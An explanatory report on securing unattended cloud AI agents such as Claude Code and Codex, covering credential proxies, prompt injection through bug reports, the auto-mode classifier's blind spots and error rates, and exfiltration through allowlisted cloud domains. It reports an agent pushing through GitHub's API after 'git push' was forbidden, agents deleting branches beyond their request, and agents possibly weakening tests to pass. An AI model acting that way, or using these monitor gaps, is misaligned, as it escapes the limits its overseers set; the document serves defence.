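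The proxy also blocks a run from deleting branches or pushing anything other than a branch, such as a release tag. According to Anthropic, it rejects GitHub API requests about repositories that aren't attached to the session and blocks downloads of their source archives, even if the repositories are public. It also blocks GraphQL, a query language GitHub offers as an alternative to its ordinary API. As a result, common commands such as "gh issue" fail, and a prompt that worked on the developer's laptop may need changes.

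The developer decides which repositories to attach. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* confirmed in September that cloud sessions can access any repository the connected GitHub account can see. GitHub lets a user install Claude's GitHub app on selected repositories only, but in Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* (2026), a tester at the company, a Japanese reseller of Claude, selected four repositories and could still open sessions on others. A company that wants to keep a repository out of the cloud therefore has to restrict the accounts' access to it on GitHub itself.

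The proxy no longer limits which branches a run can update. When Anthropic launched the cloud version of Claude Code in 2025, the proxy checked that each push went to the configured branch. In July 2026, tasks could still push only to branches whose names started with "claude/", unless the owner lifted the restriction. As of November, Claude uses such a branch by default, but a prompt can direct it to another branch, and the proxy will accept the push. A planted instruction could presumably do the same if Claude followed it.

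Any firm limit now has to come from GitHub's branch rules, which can require, for example, that changes to the main branch go through a reviewed pull request. GitHub applies these rules to the access the developer connected, so a rule the developer can bypass doesn't stop the run. A senior engineer who may override the rules in an emergency passes that permission on to the bug sorter.

Forbidding a particular command isn't enough either. Classmethod's tester had put "git push" on Claude Code's list of forbidden commands, and Claude reported that it couldn't push that way but had succeeded through GitHub's API, using a built-in tool that the tester hadn't set up. Claude found another permitted way to finish its task, and nothing in the test suggests an attack. Classmethod also points out that git's pre-push hooks, which many teams use to run security checks before code leaves a machine, don't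 run when Claude pushes through the API. Teams that depend on these checks should run them on GitHub, where they apply however the code arrives.

### Keys the agent can use but not read

Some tasks need services that have no connector. Suppose the bug sorter checks the team's monitoring service, which requires an API key, to see how often each crash has occurred. The developer can store the key as an environment variable, a named value that the machine makes available to programs. Any command that Claude runs can read it, and so can anyone else who uses the environment. In July, Anthropic still described environment variables as a place for API keys and other secrets, so tasks created then may well still contain keys.

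Anthropic now recommends a network secret for this purpose. The developer enters the key once and lists the hosts it is for. During a run, Claude sends its request without the key. After the request leaves the virtual machine, Anthropic's proxy adds the key if the destination is on the list. The monitoring service responds as usual, but the key never appears in the machine's files or variables, so a planted instruction to print every password would not reveal it.

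The proxy never adds such a key to requests for GitHub, Anthropic's API or the main public package registries. Setup scripts don't get the keys either, because they run before Claude Code connects to the proxy. A network secret works in every session in its environment, whoever starts it. If a team shares one environment, a key somebody adds for the bug sorter is available to every colleague's runs, so a separate environment for the task is safer.

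The same design can protect agents outside Anthropic's cloud, and Anthropic recommends it to companies that build their own systems around Claude. A credential proxy keeps the keys in one place, and it can log each request and refuse those that aren't on a list of permitted operations. Most traffic between a program and a web service is encrypted, so to add a key the proxy has to decrypt the request and then encrypt it again. The agent's machine must be set up to trust the proxy's certificate, or its programs will refuse the connection. Some programs also ignore proxy settings. The standard function for fetching web pages in Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, does so by default.

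A company can avoid the decryption by giving the agent a custom tool. The agent calls the tool to get last night's crash counts, and a service outside the sandbox makes the request with its own key and returns the counts. This takes more programming, but the company can decide which requests the tool will accept.

None of these arrangements limits what the key permits, so a misled bug sorter could still delete records if the monitoring key allows it. The form for network secrets has a place to enter hosts but not permitted operations, so the developer should create a read-only key if the service offers one.

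### Whose name is on the work

A cloud task uses delegated access. It belongs to one person's claude.ai account, teammates can't share it, and whatever it commits or posts appears under that person's name. A colleague who gets a Slack message from the developer at 2:10am may not realise that an agent wrote it. Commits and pull requests are easier to trace because Claude includes a link to its session by default. For Slack messages and reports, the developer has to ask for the link in the prompt.

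The arrangement also makes the team depend on the developer's GitHub connection. If that connection expires, Anthropic skips the task's runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the task off. If the developer leaves the company and loses access to GitHub, the nightly bug sorting will presumably stop within three days, and a colleague will have to rebuild the task.

An agent that acts under a person's name can also gain indirect powers. Some teams use tools that deploy software or change servers when somebody writes a certain comment on a pull request. Anthropic warns about such tools in connection with auto-fix, a related feature in which Claude responds to review comments under the user's name. A scheduled task that comments on pull requests could probably trigger them too. The tool would act on the comment because it appeared to come from an authorised developer, and the agent would have caused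 a change that its own permissions don't cover. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, with the deployment tool as the deputy.

In Claude Tag, a beta product that answers requests in Slack, Anthropic already gives Claude its own GitHub identity, so Claude appears as the author of the pull requests it opens. For Claude Code in the cloud, Classmethod suggests creating a separate GitHub account for each project, with access only to the repositories that project needs. Its tester calls this cumbersome, and it is, but it lets GitHub apply different branch rules to the agent and the developer. When they share an account, any rule that keeps the agent off a branch also keeps the developer off it.

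### What the bug sorter can reach

Suppose the developer has linked Linear, Slack, Gmail and Google Drive to claude.ai. Only Linear, where the reports from the public form arrive, and Slack have anything to do with bugs. The developer attaches one private repository, stores the monitoring key as an environment variable and clicks "Create" without opening the Connectors tab. All four connectors are then on, because Anthropic includes every linked connector by default. Claude can read and write through all of them.

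To limit what the task can reach, the developer removes Gmail and Google Drive and sets the network to None. Claude can't download packages then, but the bug sorter doesn't need them because it only reads code. The developer also replaces the key with a read-only one, stores it as a network secret, and protects the main branch with a GitHub rule that nobody can bypass.

| | With everything left on | After trimming |
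|---|---|---|
| Code | Reads the whole repository; can push to any branch the developer can, perhaps including main | Reads the whole repository; can't push directly to main but can push to other branches |
| GitHub comments | Reads and writes them in the attached repository, as the developer | The same |
| Linear | Reads and changes tickets, as the developer | The same |
| Slack | Reads and posts, as the developer | The same |
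| Gmail and Google Drive | Reads private mail and documents; writes wherever the connectors allow it | No access |
| Internet | More than 100 allowlist entries, including public cloud storage | The monitoring service, plus Claude Code's own connection to Anthropic |
| Monitoring key | Can read it, and can do whatever it permits | Can't read it; can use it to look up data |

The connector's tools and the developer's permissions determine what the agent can do in each service. If every connector is left on, a stranger's bug report might get the agent to search the developer's mail for contracts and upload them to rented storage. A second model checks many of the agent's actions during a run and might stop this. The bug-sorting task never needed the mail connector, which the developer could have removed in a few clicks. Including every connector by default saves people from having to work out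 why a task can't find their calendar, but it is a poor default for a task that reads text from strangers.

The trimmed task is much safer, though three of its rows haven't changed. The bug sorter has to read the code and write to Linear, so a planted instruction could still get it to paste private code into a ticket. If only employees can read comments in Linear, the code stays inside the company, and the worst likely outcome is wrong labels and misleading comments. If the person who filed the report gets every comment by email, the attacker receives the code directly, and no network setting would prevent it.

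The task also needs to post one summary in one Slack channel, but the connector uses the developer's account, which can probably read private conversations and may be in channels the company shares with customers. The setup form only lets the developer switch a connector on or off, so any finer limit has to come from the connector or from Slack.

The developer could also set up a separate claude.ai account for the bug sorter, linked to its own GitHub, Linear and Slack accounts. The developer could then give the GitHub account read-only access to one repository and restrict the Slack account to one channel. The team would probably have to pay for an extra seat in each service, and somebody would have to manage the logins. For a small team whose tickets are private, the trimmed task is probably good enough. A company that shows ticket comments to the public should either pay for the separate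 accounts and stop the agent from writing comments, or keep the agent away from the code and have a person work out who owns each bug.

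## Approval and review when nobody is present: Claude Code's auto mode and run history

An agent that reaches a permission prompt at 3am has to wait until somebody wakes up and answers it. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Scheduled Tasks waiting on approvals... in the middle of the night!*, jld complains of getting up to find that Antigravity, Google's coding app, had been waiting for permission to use its tools. Without prompts, the job can finish, but nobody checks what the agent does after it reads a stranger's bug report.

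Anthropic's April 2026 documentation, *Automate work with routines*, describes cloud runs with "no approval prompts during a run". The July version adds that Claude could use every tool of an included connector without asking, even to write. By November the documentation had changed, and a new cloud run now normally starts in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person. A run can still stop at a prompt, for instance after repeated blocks, and then waits until somebody opens the session and answers.

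### What the classifier sees and decides

Anthropic built auto mode for developers at their desks who had stopped reading the prompts they approved. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, gives examples of actions that auto mode should stop. One user asked for a clean-up of old branches, and the agent tried to delete every remote branch that matched a pattern. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have been somebody else's. In both cases, the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised, and no attacker was involved.

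As of November, Anthropic applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules first. Claude can then read files and edit those in the project folder without review, with a few exceptions. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests. The bug sorter can therefore search the code without review, but the classifier normally reviews its Slack posts and ticket changes.

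The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, which might bias it toward a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. If a file contains an instruction to send the team's passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't receive that text, but it can still block the upload because the user didn't ask for one. But without those results, it lacks facts Claude has. When Claude cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether Claude found that ID in a search or made it up.

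In a scheduled run, the saved prompt is normally the only user message. The standing instructions come with the cloned repository, so an outsider's pull request may also be able to add text that the classifier reads, which is another reason to filter pull requests by label.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and is biased towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before it decides. If the classifier gives no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action. A separate scanner checks tool results for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before Claude reads the results.

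Some of the default rules are relevant to the bug sorter. As of November, the classifier should block a pull request comment that works as a command to a deployment tool, and it should keep private code out of public places. A planted instruction to paste code into a public ticket would have to get past both that rule and Claude. But the classifier's input doesn't include the file the code came from, and may not show that the ticket system emails every comment to the person who filed the report. The March rules also covered pushes straight to the main branch, which the November defaults allow.

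### How often the classifier is wrong

In March, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

| Test set | Actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
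| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history.

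Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the classifier with people. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own code.

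Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Part of that gap may arise because people use the two modes for different kinds of work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when working on production infrastructure, where mistakes do the most damage.

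The comparison with human reviewers matters less for a nightly run, because no reviewer is present. A check that stops most dangerous actions is clearly better than the April arrangement, which had no check. But Anthropic says auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Independent tests on vague requests found much higher error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests for operations work, such as deleting old files, that deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. The share of unauthorised actions that went ahead rose to 81.0% when file edits that skip the classifier were included. This gap probably matters less in a cloud run, because edits to the clone change only a temporary copy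 until Claude pushes them.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of Claude Code on the same requests in November. Its classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference that could easily be chance. Codex's automatic reviewer allowed 78 of the 84 out-of-scope actions that Codex's agent proposed.

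The most likely explanation is that the classifiers weren't given the rules. Across the three products the researchers tested, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a restriction that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose objects the agent could change, and in which environment and project. They ran Claude Code's classifier on the same actions with and without this sentence. Adding it cut the rate of wrongly allowed actions from 67% to 8% and the rate of wrongly blocked ones from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the sentence added, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

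The researchers took those sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a busy developer might write one that isn't. They also didn't test against attackers. Still, the improvement is large and takes only one sentence. In the bug sorter's prompt, the developer should state that Claude may change only labels and owners, only on tickets submitted since the last run, and may post one message in one named channel.

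In a saved prompt, stating a limit works better than giving permission in advance. The classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block a push, but the prompt can't approve a particular risky action during the run. Claude Code may lose the limit if it condenses the conversation in a long session. A deny rule in the settings would still apply. An ask rule is a poor substitute in an unattended run, because the run stops and waits for an answer.

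Even a clear limit doesn't help if a command's text hides its effect. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, and in one of their two sample projects it deletes the source code and the Git history. Their system, Caper, instead runs each command in a sandbox, has a model judge what changed, and undoes the command if the model rejects the changes. In 102 tasks with destructive code hidden in a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, but it was tested with other companies' models in place of Claude, so its result isn't the rate Anthropic's customers would see. Caper would do little for the bug sorter, because it can't undo a sent Slack message.

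### The chance of a needless block

A rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long run gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. Suppose every action has the same probability p of a needless block, and a block on one action doesn't make a block on another any more or less likely. A run of n actions then avoids needless blocks with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With Anthropic's published rate, p = 0.004:

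| Actions in the run | Chance of at least one needless block |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 200 | 55% |
| 500 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

The chance of at least one needless block passes one half at 173 actions. Vorwerck describes an agent at the self-driving company Nuro that worked from 10pm to 5am and had three pull requests ready in the morning. A run like that may well involve several hundred actions, so its owner should expect one or two needless blocks.

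A single block seldom matters, because Claude receives a reason and usually tries something else. The run stops for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If blocks were independent, needless blocks would almost never stop a run. The chance of three in a row somewhere in 500 actions would be about 1 in 31,000, and reaching 20 would take 5,000 actions on average.

But the independence assumption is wrong. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. If it doesn't recognise the team's monitoring service as trusted, it may block every request to that service. Errors then cluster in a few runs, so the formula overstates how many runs have at least one needless block and badly understates how many stall. A task that stalls once will probably stall every night until an administrator adds the missing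 service to the trusted list.

The rate also depends on the work. At the 37% Yang and colleagues measured on vague requests, a run of five reviewed actions would have a 90% chance of at least one needless block. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained a block of any kind. At Anthropic's rate, a session of about 26 actions would have a 10% chance of a needless block, so that rate is at least plausible for everyday work, though some of Gusto's blocks were presumably justified.

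In March, Anthropic ended a run that reached the limit if the run could not ask a person. As of November, a scripted run that cannot show a prompt skips the blocked action and continues. A cloud scheduled task can show a prompt in its session, so it waits. The owner then finds an unfinished job in the morning, much like jld's, though the classifier will have let most runs finish.

### What "Succeeded" means

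Each task's page has a History list that marks each finished run as Succeeded, Failed or Cancelled. Anthropic defines these statuses by how the session ended, so a run counts as Succeeded if it ended without Claude Code reporting a failure, even if Claude did none of the work. Cancelled can also be misleading, because a successful run changes to Cancelled when its owner archives the session.

If the Linear connector stops working one night, the bug sorter can't read any reports, but it still posts "no new bugs" in Slack and ends normally. Its History row looks the same as after a good night. Real Python's *Agents That Run Your Week*, the outline of a course on scheduled agents, calls this "success on nothing". Blocked network requests and missing tools appear only in the transcript, the full record of the session, which the owner can open from the list. In July, Anthropic marked such runs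 green and warned that the colour did not show whether the task had worked.

Reading a transcript every morning would use up much of the time the task saves. For a quick diagnosis, the owner can instead ask Claude in the terminal why last night's run did nothing, and Claude reads the log and reports errors, refused actions and the final result. If the owner suspects an attack, they should read the transcript themselves, because the log may contain the same planted text that misled the first run and could mislead Claude again.

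### Runs that never start

A run that never starts leaves no transcript. Anthropic skips a task's runs when its GitHub connection has expired. If the developer reconnects within 72 hours, the task resumes by itself. After that, somebody also has to turn it back on. If an account has used up its subscription allowance and hasn't turned on extra paid usage, its runs are rejected until the allowance resets. A paused subscription puts every task on hold, and the owner has to turn each one back on after paying again.

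None of this raises an ordinary error, because a program has to be running to report that it failed. The oldest schedulers have the same problem. Davidovič, in *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, explains that ordinary cron starts a job and then doesn't track it. When it's unclear whether a job has started, Google's own version generally skips it rather than risk starting it twice, because a team can run a missed job later but can't recall a newsletter that went out twice. Davidovič therefore wants job owners to monitor their jobs, for example by checking their effects independently.

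The scheduler can break too. On 8 March 2026, Claude Desktop froze for some users with scheduled tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Desktop app unresponsive* (2026) traces the fault to the start of daylight saving time, when the app looked for tasks in an hour that the clocks had skipped and got stuck in a loop. In most of the United States that hour starts at 2am, a popular time for nightly jobs. The fault affected the desktop app, not the cloud scheduler, but anyone relying on the frozen app to report a missed run would not have received that report.

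### A check that expects finished work

The usual remedy is a dead man's switch, an alarm that goes off when an expected signal doesn't arrive. For example, a scheduled backup can send a signal to the monitoring program Healthchecks after it finishes successfully. If the signal doesn't come, because the backup failed or the computer was off, Healthchecks alerts the owner.

An agent needs a stricter version, because a session can end without an error after doing nothing. The signal should depend on evidence of finished work, and an ordinary script should look for that evidence. For the bug sorter, the team could set it up like this:

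1. Claude posts a summary every night, even when there are no new reports, and includes the number of reports it read.
2. At 6am, a script outside Anthropic's cloud looks for a summary with today's date.
3. The script counts the night's reports in Linear, compares that number with the one in the summary, and checks that every report has a label.
4. If everything matches, the script sends a signal to a monitoring service. If no signal arrives by 6:15, the service alerts the developer.

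This catches the expired GitHub connection, the run stuck at a prompt and the broken Linear connector, because each leaves reports unlabelled or the summary missing. It also catches a failure of the script, because a failed script would send no signal. The monitoring service has to run somewhere other than where the script runs, or the same outage could stop both. Claude shouldn't send the signal, since a misled or mistaken agent could report success even when the run had failed.

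The script can't check whether the labels are right, so somebody should still review a few tickets each week. It also won't detect a run that sorts every bug but leaks code. To catch such a run, the developer could have the script list all overnight activity under the developer's name, including pushes, comments and messages. The agent uses the developer's accounts, so these records don't distinguish its actions from the developer's, but the developer is normally asleep at 2am. A push at that hour would stand out because the agent should only be sorting tickets.

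## Codex cloud: secrets removed and the network cut before the agent starts

A planted instruction can do little harm if the agent that follows it has no passwords and no network connection. OpenAI built the cloud version of Codex around this idea. In the design OpenAI documented until September 2026, a script prepares the machine, using the internet and any passwords it needs. Codex then removes the passwords and cuts the network before the agent starts. The new Codex Cloud, which VeitB announced on 30 September, handles passwords differently, and it is unclear how much of the older design still applies.

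### How a two-phase run works

OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, in its April 2026 version, describes a run like this:

1. Codex creates a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and copies the repository into it at the chosen branch or commit.
2. A setup script installs what the project needs. It has full internet access and can read the secrets the user has stored, such as a password for a private package registry.
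3. Codex removes the secrets and applies the network setting, which is off unless somebody has changed it.
4. The agent works in a terminal, where it edits code, runs the tests and tries to check its own work.
5. The agent presents its answer and a diff, which lists the lines it changed. A person can then open a pull request or ask for more work.

The model itself runs elsewhere on OpenAI's servers. "Offline" here means that commands inside the container can't reach the internet.

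The container keeps the agent away from the developer's computer. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026), a guide from a security vendor, points out that the Codex desktop app can read any file on the user's machine, while a cloud run gets only the code files supplied at the start. With the secrets removed, a misled agent can't read the registry password.

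Cutting the network stops the agent from sending code out and from fetching text that might contain planted instructions. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The report contains an instruction to run a command that posts the latest commit message to a stranger's server. With the network off, the agent can't open the report. If the user pastes the text into the prompt, the agent may still run the command, but the upload fails.

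The diff still leaves the container, and a misled agent could hide harmful code in it. Many teams automatically run their tests on every new pull request, using a server with network access and its own keys. Harmful code could run there before anyone has read it, so the developer should read the diff before opening the pull request.

### Secrets that survive the removal

Codex removes secrets before the agent starts but keeps environment variables for the whole task, so a developer who stores an API key as an environment variable gives the agent access to it. This is an easy mistake because a task that needs the key while the agent is working will fail if the key is stored as a secret, and storing it as a variable fixes the failure.

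In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer with this problem considers having the setup script copy the secrets into the agent's environment, but concludes that this would be equivalent to using variables and take more work. Another user refuses to let any secret into a model's context and, when working locally, gives the agent tools that have the key in their code.

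A setup script can also leave a copy of a secret behind by accident. The script runs in a separate shell session, so the variables it sets are lost when it ends. OpenAI suggests saving variables that need to last in .bashrc, a file of commands that the shell runs when it starts. If a developer saves a secret this way, the agent still gets that copy after Codex removes the original.

Private packages create a similar problem. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, another forum thread, a developer needs a GitHub token to download them and has the setup script write it into git's configuration. Git keeps that configuration in a plain text file, so the token would still be there when the agent starts. OpenAI doesn't mention searching for such copies, so the script should delete them as its last step.

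### Hostile packages and the shared cache

A malicious package has more access during setup than a misled agent has later. Package managers such as npm can run a package's own code during installation, when the secrets are available and the network is open. The package could send out both the secrets and the repository before the agent starts. The network setting wouldn't prevent this because it applies only to the agent.

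A lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, makes this less likely because a newly published malicious version isn't installed automatically. CodeReport Global's guide *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026) uses a command that installs from a lockfile in its example. A lockfile helps less when the task concerns an outsider's pull request, since the outsider may have changed the lockfile too.

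Codex keeps a prepared container for up to 12 hours so that later tasks start faster. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares that container. If one developer's setup script installs a hostile package at 9am, colleagues' tasks may start with that package, and any token the script left behind, until the evening. Codex saves the container after setup and before the agent works in it, so one person's misled agent presumably can't affect a colleague's run through the shared container.

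Codex rebuilds the container when somebody changes the scripts, variables or secrets, but not for every change to the repository. A team that deletes a bad package from its dependency list should therefore also press "Reset cache". If a job runs once a night, the cache will often have expired by the next run, and Codex will install everything again. That removes yesterday's packages, but without a lockfile it may bring in new ones that nobody has checked.

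The service also needs its own credential to copy the repository. *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* (Apostol, 2026) describes a flaw in how Codex created tasks. An attacker could put a command in a branch name, and Codex would run it, exposing users' GitHub tokens. Removing the user's secrets later in the run would probably not have helped, because the command ran earlier and exposed a different credential.

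### Turning the network back on

Users can turn the network on for each environment separately. These were the options as of September 2026, with the risk ratings PromptArmor gave them in May:

| Setting | What the agent can reach | PromptArmor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Off (the default) | Nothing | Recommended |
| On, with an empty list | Only the domains the user adds | Medium |
| On, with "Common dependencies" | 71 preset domains, plus any the user adds | High |
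| On, with all domains | The whole internet | Critical |

The user can also limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information without changing anything. This blocks a git push or a new comment on a bug report. An agent can still leak a password or a piece of code by putting it in the URL of a GET request, where whoever runs the receiving server can read it.

All outbound traffic, including traffic during setup, passes through a proxy that OpenAI says is for security and abuse prevention. OpenAI documents only two checks on the agent's requests, one on the destination and one on the HTTP method, so a request that passes both can apparently carry any content. For Codex on a user's own computer, OpenAI also describes a check that blocks hostnames resolving to private network addresses, but its cloud pages don't mention one.

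The preset list consists mostly of sites that supply software packages and programming tools, so users don't have to find out by trial and error which domains a project needs. But it also includes domains where outsiders can run servers. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger searched the list in 2025 for a domain that an attacker could use and found one that belongs to a large cloud provider. A customer who rents a server there can give it an address ending in the provider's domain, and the allowlist then accepts it. Limiting the agent to GET requests wouldn't prevent it from contacting such a server.

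PromptArmor wrote in May 2026 that the attack still worked, and that attackers can prepare for the preset because they know many users rely on it. PromptArmor profits when customers worry about such risks, but anyone can check its central claim against OpenAI's published list.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly. In September, its published preset still contained the same 71 domains, including the one Rehberger had used. OpenAI has warned users about the general danger since at least June 2025, when Willison published a screenshot of the settings. The screenshot shows a warning that internet access can expose code and secrets, and advice to allow only necessary domains and methods. The preset doesn't fit that advice very well, since few projects need all 71 domains.

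Many projects don't need the preset, because the setup script can download the packages before the agent starts. For the rest, PromptArmor recommends starting with an empty list, adding only a few vetted domains, and using a separate environment for each use. Data can still leak through a trusted service if the attacker has an account there, as in the Cowork attack, so a short list reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

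### A nightly test repair

Suppose a team wants Codex to spend the night repairing any tests that broke during the day. As of October 2026, OpenAI hadn't clearly documented a way to schedule cloud coding tasks, so a developer might start the job before going home.

The setup script installs the packages in the lockfile, using a token for the private ones, and then deletes its copy of the token. The agent then has the code, the tests and the tools to run them, so it can work all night without a network connection and leave a diff for the developer to read in the morning. If the agent follows an instruction in a package comment to upload the code, the upload fails.

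If a fix requires a newer version of a package, the agent can't download it and should report that. Tests that contact a live service are a bigger problem, because they fail offline even when the code is fine. An agent told to make every test pass might delete such a test or rewrite it so that it always succeeds. The developer should therefore name those tests in the prompt, tell the agent not to change them, and be suspicious of any change that makes a test less strict.

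These drawbacks are minor for a job like this. The agent needs neither a password nor internet access, so the team can keep every default setting.

### A daily report from a live service

Another team might want a morning report on the previous day's errors, using data from its monitoring service. The agent needs network access to the service and a key to log in. If the team stores the key as a secret, Codex removes it before the agent can use it. The obvious workaround is to store the key as a variable and turn on network access.

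The agent then reads error messages, which may include text typed by strangers, while it holds a key and a working connection. The two phases are meant to prevent this combination. The container still keeps the agent away from the developer's laptop, and an allowlist with a single domain still blocks most ways to send data out. But if the team picks "Common dependencies" and adds the monitoring service to it, a planted error message could get the agent to send the key and the code to a server the attacker rents.

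The team can keep much more of the protection by moving the download into setup. The setup script logs in with a read-only key, saves yesterday's errors to a file and ends. Codex then removes the key and cuts the network, and the agent writes the report from the file. A planted error message could still distort the report, but it couldn't get the agent to send anything out.

One drawback is that Codex skips the setup script when it reuses a cached container, so the agent might summarise old data. Codex does run a separate maintenance script each time, which could fetch the new errors, but OpenAI says only that setup scripts can read secrets, and it is unclear whether that includes the maintenance script. In a shared environment, colleagues' tasks could also read the saved file. The arrangement also fails if the agent has to decide what to look up next, for example by following one error through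 several systems, because that requires live access.

The new Codex Cloud suits such a job better. According to CodeReport Global, a user can store a key as a network secret, and a credential proxy much like Anthropic's adds it to requests to the services the user has listed. The key should be read-only here too. OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement, where possible, to companies that build their own products on its Agents API.

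The new service also replaces the older design's setup script with Codex, which inspects the project, then prepares and tests the environment. The user publishes the result for later tasks. A model therefore reads the project's files during setup, when it presumably has network access to install packages. A planted instruction that misled Codex during setup could affect every task that starts from the published environment. The user should read the setup report and the prepared files before publishing, particularly if colleagues will also use them.

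Each new task starts from a clean copy of the published environment, but an existing task keeps its files and any tools the agent installed. For a daily report, starting a new task each morning is safer than continuing yesterday's.

It is unclear whether the network is still off by default. CodeReport Global suggests starting with a preset for package managers or with only chosen domains, and says workspace settings can restrict access further. Those settings would be an improvement for companies, since PromptArmor found in May that users configured network access for their own cloud environments.

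自由時報's *ChatGPT網頁版整合新版Codex！不用GitHub也能直接開發程式* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had brought Codex cloud to ChatGPT's website, where accounts with a default environment can start a project without connecting GitHub. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reports that the agent can also use a browser and a desktop to test apps. A browser with internet access would be another way for planted text to reach the agent.

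If the monitoring service is on the company's private network, the team can connect the container to it through Tailscale, a service that links computers into a private network. Tailscale warns that Codex could by default reach nearly everything on that network. Codex can't use the remote login program SSH over the connection, and other machines can't open connections to the container, but Codex can reach internal websites and APIs. Tailscale advises tagging the key that connects Codex, so that its machines follow their own rules instead of inheriting the access of the person who created the key. For the daily report, one rule allowing access only to the monitoring service is enough.

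## ChatGPT workspace agents and Gemini Spark: office work through people's accounts

Codex can often work without passwords because a coding task may need only the code. OpenAI's workspace agents and Google's Gemini Spark do office work, such as answering questions about invoices or preparing someone for a meeting, which requires access to a real mailbox and calendar while the agent reads text written by strangers. A workspace agent belongs to a company, where one employee builds it and colleagues use it in ChatGPT or Slack. Spark is a personal assistant that works through one person's Google account.

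### Whose account a workspace agent uses

Someone in a finance department might build an agent to answer colleagues' questions about suppliers, such as whether a bill has been paid, and to post a list of overdue invoices at six every morning. The invoices arrive by email, so the agent needs access to a mailbox.

As of October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two options the builder has for each connected app. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent logs in as themselves, and the agent gets that person's access. With an agent-owned account, everyone who runs the agent uses the same connection. The term "agent-owned" is a little misleading, because the connection can be the builder's own Gmail login. The term doesn't mean that the agent has its own account in the company's directory, which Microsoft's Entra Agent ID provides.

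The end-user option is safer. It follows David C's recommendation that a model handling a person's text should have no more rights than that person. But the user has to be there to log in, and OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack can't pause a run while each user does so. OpenAI therefore requires shared connections for every app an agent uses in Slack. Other runs without a person in the conversation generally rely on shared connections too.

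Claude's cloud tasks also run on a stored login, but each task serves one owner, while a workspace agent can have hundreds of users.

### How colleagues can reach the builder's mailbox

The suppliers already email the builder, so the quickest way to finish the invoice agent is to connect the builder's own Gmail as the agent-owned account. The builder tests the agent with a few questions and publishes it to the company directory. When a colleague asks whether a printing firm has been paid, the agent searches the builder's mailbox and finds the receipt. It can also search that mailbox when another colleague asks what the finance team has been told about this year's pay rises.

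A colleague can use the agent to read the builder's email without any attack or planted instruction. Gmail receives a valid request through the builder's connection, with no sign that someone else asked the question, so the agent is another confused deputy. The builder could instruct the agent to discuss only invoices, but then the model has to judge which questions are about invoices, and a colleague can keep rephrasing. OpenAI warns that anyone who can use such an agent may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator".

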